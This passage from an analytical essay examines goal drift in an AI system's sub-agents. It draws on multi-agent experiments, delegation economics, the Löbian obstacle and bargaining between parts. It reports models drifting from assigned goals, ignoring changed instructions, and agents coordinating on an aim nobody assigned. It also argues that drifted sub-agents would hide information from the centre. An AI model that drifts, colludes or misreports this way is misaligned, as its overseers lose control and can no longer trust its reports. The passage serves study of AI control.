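Some experiments test whether drift can pass from one agent to another. Arike and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet take over from GPT-4o mini after the profit-seeking phase. Claude then bought some of the wrong stocks, which it had never done after its own runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

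Menon and colleagues found a clearer effect when they took a single 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let newer models continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they worked from the beginning, generally moved even further from the goal. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to it consistently. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 always recovered within ten steps.

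Part of this drift may be a failure to undo earlier trades rather than a change of goal. The new agent took over a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, and in the harder version many models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old holdings. How much drift an agent inherits also depends heavily on the task. The effect was much weaker in a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over under pressure.

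These experiments most closely resemble drift between parts, because a flaw in one agent's work changes what another agent does. A centre that replaced a drifting sub-agent with a better model might not solve the problem if the new model read the old records.

Giving the same sub-agent a new goal may not work either. In another test, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The researchers had edited the original instructions without sending a message about the change, so a centre that announced it might do better.

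### Why copies may drift together

Now suppose, as an illustration, that a system has 1,000 parts, and that each has a 0.1% chance of drifting in a given year. If the parts are independent, the chance that none of them drifts is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

There is a 63% chance that at least one part drifts, even though each part is very reliable.

Exact copies are not independent, because they share the same weights and therefore the same hidden flaws. In the extreme case, whatever makes one copy drift makes them all drift:

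| | Independent parts | Copies that always drift together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that drift | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none drifts | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that all drift | Practically zero | 0.1% |

If the sub-agents are copies of one another, it is much less likely that any of them will drift, but far more likely that all of them will. Having all of them drift may be the greater danger. If one of 1,000 independent sub-agents drifts, the other 999 may notice and stop it, but if all the copies drift, none is left to correct the others. Hendrycks makes a similar point about variety in general, which he compares to a farmer planting several kinds of seed so that one disease can't destroy the whole field.

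Real copies would probably fall between the two columns, since they have different experiences but the same training. In the coding experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke instructions that conflicted with privacy or security more readily than instructions that favoured them. If a model's trained values determine which way it drifts, copies under similar pressure will tend to drift the same way. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had coordinated on an aim that nobody had assigned them, while others had not joined in.

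Sub-agents that began with different weights can also drift together if they communicate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep adapting to each other's understanding of a task until their shared understanding no longer matches what the principal meant. A centre that checked for drift by comparing these agents with each other would miss it, because they would all agree.

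## Whether an optimiser would accept the risk of drift

Participants in an early online exchange about singletons disagreed about whether an AI would accept the risk of drift. One was 90% confident that no single AI would come to dominate the reachable universe, because the arrangement would be unstable. Signals take time to travel, so the AI would need sub-agents in distant places. To control them strictly, it would have to restrict their design and abilities, which would make them worse at their jobs than unrestricted agents. If it gave them real autonomy, they might act against its higher goals. The participant compared this to armies, where units that can make decisions in the field usually fight better than units that have to wait for orders.

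Another participant replied that ant colonies generally don't have this problem. On this view, people are unreliable delegates because evolution made each of us selfish, and a designer need not make a sub-agent selfish. Others answered with examples of conflict in biology. There is some evidence that worker bees favour their closest relatives when they choose which larvae to raise as queens, and in cancer some of the body's own cells multiply at its expense.

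Software can be copied far more reliably than cells. If a system stores every bit three times, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption, a majority vote gives the wrong answer only about three times in a trillion. A species could not copy its genes this accurately and still adapt, because adaptation depends on mutation. But a sub-agent in unfamiliar conditions has to learn, and exact copying does not prevent the changes that learning makes.

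The defenders of the singleton accepted that control would have drawbacks. They thought an AI might still choose it if losing its unity would be worse, for example because its former parts would race each other to use up the universe's resources. One sceptic thought control would remove all of the sub-agents' adaptability, since each would need its instructions in permanent memory, regular resets of everything else, and a mechanism to destroy itself if the permanent memory failed. Another participant answered that failing to think of a better design is only weak evidence that none exists.

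Both sides therefore allowed that an AI might stay whole, and disagreed mainly about how much it would lose by doing so. The comparison with armies supports giving sub-agents less autonomy than it seems to, because a military unit may decide how to take a hill but not which war to fight. Armies also rely on soldiers who have lives and interests of their own. In a later discussion of AI sub-agents, one writer noted that companies align their employees through a shared culture, which can stop the companies from adapting when conditions change. Another replied that sub-agents that really wanted to serve the centre could have an army's discipline and still do ordinary economic work.

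### What autonomy buys

Aghion and Tirole (1997) model the trade-off mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A principal and an agent must choose one of several projects, and at first neither knows which are good. The principal learns the payoffs with probability $E$ and the agent with probability $e$, and each can raise that probability with more effort. The principal's favourite project earns her $B$, while the agent's favourite earns her $\alpha B$, where $\alpha$ is at most 1 and measures how well his choice suits her. The agent gets $b$ from his own favourite and $\beta b$ from hers.

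If the principal keeps the right to decide, she chooses her favourite when she is informed, and otherwise accepts the agent's suggestion. Leaving out the cost of her own effort, she expects

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

If she gives up that right, the agent chooses his favourite when he is informed, and she expects

$$e\,\alpha B + (1-e)\,EB.$$

If effort is the same whether or not the principal delegates, delegating lowers her expected payoff by $eE(1-\alpha)B$, because who decides matters only when both she and the agent are informed. However, the agent makes more effort when she can't overrule him.

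Suppose, with invented numbers, that the principal is informed 30% of the time, $B$ is 100, the agent gets half as much from her favourite as from his own, and his cost of effort is $be^2/2$. He is then informed 70% of the time when she can overrule him and 85% when she can't.

| Value of $\alpha$ | Principal decides | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 47.0 |
| 0.7 | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| 0.9 | 74.1 | 81.0 |
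| 1.0 | 79.0 | 89.5 |

Delegation is better for the principal once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.71. *Contract Complexity, Incentives and the Value of Delegation* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1997) finds a similar trade-off for a manager who makes contracts with other agents. The principal loses some control, but decisions can respond better to what the manager knows, which is sometimes worth more than the lost control.

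Aghion and Tirole also distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control. A principal who oversees too many activities to investigate them all approves most proposals because she doesn't know enough to improve on them. Similarly, an AI system could keep the right to overrule 1,000 sub-agents but have time to examine only ten. The other 990 would have considerable real authority, even though the system could revoke it at any moment. Urgent decisions have the same effect because they leave no time to investigate.

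### When the delegator designs the delegate

The model takes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as given, although Aghion and Tirole mention that a principal might influence them through recruitment, training and rules. An optimiser that builds its own sub-agents would try to set both to 1. The principal's two payoffs then become the same,

$$(E + e - eE)\,B,$$

and the agent makes the same effort under both arrangements, because being overruled costs him nothing. The optimiser would therefore have no reason to give up the right to decide in order to get more effort. It might still let a sub-agent act alone because of delay, but it could keep the right to recall it.

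Other parts of the model also depend on human nature. The agent dislikes effort and may refuse the job if the terms are bad. Aghion and Tirole point out that letting employees choose their own clothes and hairstyles helps keep them willing to do the job, with little effect on how hard they work. A sub-agent doesn't need to be persuaded to take the job or to work hard at it, unless its designer or its training has given it such preferences.

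In other ways the model may make delegation look safer than it is. The principal knows how well the agent's interests match hers, and the match never changes, whereas a centre may not notice that a sub-agent has drifted. In the main version, the agent's favourite project always earns the principal something, but a sub-agent that took over the system's resources could leave the centre with nothing.

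Keeping tight control can even make drift harder to find. In an extension of the model, an agent whose interests differ enough from the principal's hides information, because the principal would overrule the agent more often if she knew more. An independent agent has less reason to hide it. A sub-agent that has drifted and knows the centre would correct it has the same reason to send poor reports.

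### How much risk a gain can justify

Suppose, as an illustration, that splitting increases the value of everything a system achieves by a fraction $g$, but carries a probability $p$ of losing it all. An optimiser that maximises expected value should split only if

$$(1+g)(1-p) > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

An optimiser would therefore accept a risk of at most about 9% for a 10% gain in value, about 1% for a 1% gain, and 50% for a doubling.

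A recurring risk adds up. If the 10% gain comes once, at the end, and there is a 1% chance of disaster each year, splitting is worthwhile for nine years but not for ten, when the total risk reaches 9.6%. If the gain comes every year, the acceptable risk depends on how much the system values the future. An optimiser that counts each year as 99% as important as the year before should accept an annual risk of at most about 0.1%. One that cared equally about every future year, without end, could not accept any constant annual risk for such a gain.

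Three changes to the example make splitting more attractive:

- If splitting raises the system's annual growth from 5% to 6%, the gain compounds as well, and an annual risk of up to about 0.9% is acceptable.
- If a drifted sub-agent can destroy only a tenth of the total value, the optimiser can accept a 90% chance of that happening in return for a 10% gain.
- If an undivided system has a 5% chance of losing everything to a rival, and splitting removes that danger, the acceptable risk from drift rises from 9% to almost 14%.

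Limiting the damage that one part can do therefore helps far more than modestly reducing the chance of drift. A secure singleton also has less reason to gamble than a system with rivals, which supports the reply that it might accept lower efficiency to avoid splitting. The early participant expected the conflict over control to be worst while an AI was still trying to become a singleton.

A system can limit the total risk from repeated changes by accepting a smaller risk each time. If it allows a 0.5% chance of error for the first change to a sub-agent, 0.25% for the second, and half as much each time after that, the total never exceeds 1%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an architecture that uses a fixed error budget of this general kind. It accepts only modifications that pass a statistical test, and it keeps the underlying model frozen. The test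 can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces, so some of the safety comes from giving up adaptability.

### Reasons to expect loyal parts

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable AI would usually try to preserve its goals. An agent that loves books would resist a change that made it enjoy burning them, because it judges the change by its present goals. The same reasoning applies to creating sub-agents. A system that wants a house has no reason to create a builder that cares only about stairs, unless it can't make one that cares about the whole house.

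This gives an optimiser a motive to prevent drift, but not the ability. Bostrom observes that an AI's modules need not have private interests, but that doesn't mean they will lack them. If the modules come from training, the designer may not know what interests they have acquired.

Carl Shulman described a more practical method in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He considered software copies of human brains, and expected competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related copies that would sacrifice themselves for the group. A group could test one individual thoroughly, save it in a state known to be loyal, and make copies for particular jobs. It could then delete the copies, or return them to the saved state, before they had changed much.

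Shulman's copies begin with all the selfish interests of a human being, so the argument doesn't depend on a designer who can write perfect goals. It does depend on tests that predict how a copy will behave in its real job, and any flaw the tests miss will be present in every copy. The method also works less well for the jobs where sub-agents are most useful, since a copy that spends ten years on Mars has to learn things that nobody could have tested beforehand.

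### The Löbian obstacle

A more cautious optimiser might demand proof that its sub-agents will stay loyal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why such proof is hard to obtain, even for an agent that reasons perfectly. They asked when an agent can approve building another agent like itself, which can then build another. They called this tiling because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

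Suppose a parent agent uses a formal theory $T$, a set of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic, and acts only when $T$ proves that an action is safe. It wants to build a child that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Writing $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", the parent reasons as follows:

1. The child takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
2. So if the child takes action $a$, then $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a)$.
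3. Therefore $a$ is safe.

The last step assumes that whatever $T$ proves is true, written as $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Löb's theorem (1955) implies that $T$ can prove this for a sentence $\varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$. The parent would therefore have to prove in advance that each of the child's actions is safe. This makes the child much less useful, because the parent built it to work out things that the parent had not.

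The proof of the theorem uses a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to $\Box L \to \varphi$, which means "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$ is true".

1. If $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L \to \varphi$. It can check its own proof of $L$, so it proves $\Box L$ too, and therefore $\varphi$.
2. $T$ can follow that argument, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$.
3. Now suppose $T$ trusts its proofs of $\varphi$, so that it proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Combining this with the previous step gives $\Box L \to \varphi$.
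4. But that is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ has proved $L$. By the first step, it also proves $\varphi$.

The argument works for any sentence $\varphi$. If a theory proved "if $\varphi$ is provable in this theory, then $\varphi$" for every $\varphi$, it would therefore prove every sentence, including that 0 equals 1.

The parent can avoid the problem by giving the child a weaker theory, whose proofs the parent's theory can show to be trustworthy. The child's children then need a still weaker theory, and the chain eventually ends. This limit matters less for a wide hierarchy, where ten levels are enough for billions of agents, than for a long succession of agents. A system that replaced its sub-agents every day, with each generation approving the next, would use up ten levels in ten days. Weaker theories also prove less, so the later agents would be less capable.

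Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways around the obstacle. In one, the theory contains an unspecified number $k$. When the child proves that an action is safe for $k$ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for $k-1$ steps. The theory remains consistent however large $k$ is, but it is unclear what believing it would mean for a real agent. Another lets the agents trust each other, but only because they believe that standard set theory contains a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include self-referring sentences, and offers two replacements that avoid this.

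Critics doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice, because programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs even though no general method works for every program. One defender replied that a mind modifying itself a billion times would need more confidence in each change than ordinary reasoning can provide. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of error per change would leave a 63% chance of at least one error over a billion changes. But formal proof would remove these errors only if it covered everything that could go wrong, including the hardware and the definition of "safe".

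### Trust without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need to prove that its successor is safe. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They say that one agent trusts another when, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other.

They prove this kind of self-trust for updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. It then has no reason to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation, so no part of it has to trust another.

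In the other version, the agent makes each choice separately, as a sub-agent would. Separate choices can go wrong even if the goal stays the same. In Demski and colleagues' example, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It gets \$10 for pressing green twice, \$5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, it does better to press red. To prove that this version trusts itself, they have to assume that it never gets stuck on a worse option in this way. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for a better one.

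They describe all their results as sketches. A page about Demski's research programme at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, proposes new work on when one reasoner with limited computing power should trust another. An optimiser may therefore be able to trust its sub-agents without proof, but nobody has yet shown how a realistic one could justify that trust.

### Specialisation and internal politics

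In *God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, Wolf Tivy makes the stronger claim that no singleton can remain unified. He argues that any specialisation that requires sub-agencies creates political division. Intelligence agencies, branches of the military and powerful cities all develop their own politics, and their practical incentives conflict even if they agree on ultimate values. Without an outside enemy, nothing forces these factions to cooperate, so each tries to become more independent of the others.

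Tivy adds that uncertainty can divide a system. A superintelligence might not know whether to base its technology on something like industry or on self-replicating machines. If it could compare them only by building both on a large scale, the two projects would compete for space and resources.

His examples show that specialisation and internal politics often occur together, but human institutions have features that sub-agents may lack. Officials have careers, and their pay and status may depend on their agency's budget. They can't be copied, returned to an earlier state, or made to reveal everything they know. The fact that no human institution has stayed unified forever is therefore weak evidence about a system that can copy its parts, restore them, and make them reveal everything they know.

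Better evidence suggests that the conflict comes from giving the parts separate rewards rather than from specialisation itself. In an experiment by Jha and colleagues, copies of one model cooperated when they shared a reward and stopped when each had its own. Specialists in a mixture-of-experts network don't compete for territory, because they have no objectives of their own. A centre that judged its industrial project only by industrial output would create the rivalry that Tivy describes. If it judged both projects by their contribution to the whole, the agents running the less promising one would have no reason to defend its budget.

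That doesn't completely remove the problem. Each project would mostly see evidence about its own technology, and each might honestly believe that it deserved the resources. It can also be hard to measure what one project contributes to the whole, so the centre may have to use a local score after all. Tivy is probably right that a very large system would have persistent internal disagreements, but he gives much less reason to think that they must end in war.

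He also cites Löb's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems as signs that no system can fully model its own consequences. These theorems limit what a system can prove, but a system can work well without proving that it will. Löb's theorem even helps programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a result by Andrew Critch and colleagues about a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit $k$, that the opponent will cooperate too.

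When this program meets an exact copy of itself, each one's choice depends on the other's. If there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length says that when having such a proof would make a statement true, the proof exists, provided $k$ is large enough. The two programs therefore cooperate. In the earlier example of copies at two sites, each would share the power even though its goal was to get all of it for its own site.

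The result requires programs that can read each other's code and prove what it does. Nobody can do that for a large neural network, and copies that have learned different things may no longer match. Still, Tivy's argument would need self-reference to make conflict between the parts inevitable, and the result shows that it doesn't.

### Dividing without letting go

An optimiser has options between staying undivided and splitting into permanent, independent parts. It can limit how long a sub-agent lasts, what the sub-agent may do, or how much it knows that the centre doesn't.

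| Form of division | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary sub-agents | The time in which a part can change | Each new part has to learn the job again |
| Periodic resets | How long a drifted part keeps acting | Local experience, unless the centre saves it |
| Narrow tasks | The damage that one part can do | Help when something unexpected happens |
| Shared memory | Differences between the parts' beliefs | Communication, and errors that reach every part |
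| Delegation that the centre can revoke | Large departures from the goal | Checking, and undoing work already under way |

If a part becomes more likely to drift as it gains experience, regular resets prevent some of the drift. If the risk is the same every day, resets don't make drift rarer, but they end it sooner. A part that drifts will act on its new goal for about five days on average if it is reset every ten days, and for about six months if it is reset once a year.

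Resets work better if the centre stores what the sub-agent has learned, but the stored records can lead the next sub-agent astray, as Menon and colleagues found when models continued another model's run. Shared memory could do this to all the sub-agents at once. The centre could reduce this risk by keeping observations, such as a supplier's delivery dates, and discarding the sub-agent's plans and its interpretation of its instructions.

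The last row of the table corresponds to what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent can start a project without permission, and the principal can stop it later, but stopping it causes her some loss. She stops it only if letting it continue would cause a greater loss. A sub-agent could therefore depart from the goal indefinitely if each departure was too small to be worth reversing. To prevent this, the centre would have to add up the losses from the departures and compare the total with the loss from replacing the sub-agent.

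These methods work best together where messages are quick and jobs are short. A sub-agent at a distant site needs to last longer, have wider powers and know more that the centre doesn't, so every limit reduces its usefulness more. The optimiser might reasonably use temporary sub-agents on Earth and accept more risk on Mars, or decide that some distant projects are not worth pursuing.

### Bargaining back into one agent

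If the parts have drifted and now want different things, they might still come to act as one agent by making agreements with each other. John Wentworth's online essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) suggests that they may not have to, because a group can be hard to exploit without becoming one agent. For example, a committee whose members can each veto any change never accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards, yet it need not behave as though it had a single utility function.

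Wentworth and David Lorell revised this view in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argued that such a committee misses opportunities, and that its members can gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. For example, suppose that two parts will face one of two proposals, each equally likely:

| | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | +3 | −1 |
| Second proposal | −1 | +3 |

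With vetoes, B blocks the first proposal and A blocks the second, so both parts get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever proposal comes up, each can expect a gain of 1. They then behave like one agent that maximises $U_A + U_B$. Other agreements could weight the two parts differently, but the pair would still maximise one combined objective.

The parts have to make this agreement before they know which proposal they will face, and they need a way to enforce it. Otherwise the part that loses will want to withdraw. Parts that disagree about the probabilities may also find it harder to keep to one combined objective as they learn more. Copies that can inspect each other may manage all this more easily than people do, but the ability to cooperate may not come with other abilities. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026)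 argues that an AI trained to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback is unlikely to be cooperative, even if it is extremely good at solving tasks. A sub-agent trained alone on a narrow job might have the same weakness.

Even a successful bargain may not restore the original goal. If one part of the house-building system now cares only about stairs and another only about roofs, they can agree on a house with an excellent roof and stairs but no bedrooms. The weight each part's goal received would also depend on what that part could do without an agreement, so a part that had gathered more resources could demand more. The centre might still want bedrooms, but it would have to offer the parts something they needed in return, such as computing power or permission to make copies.
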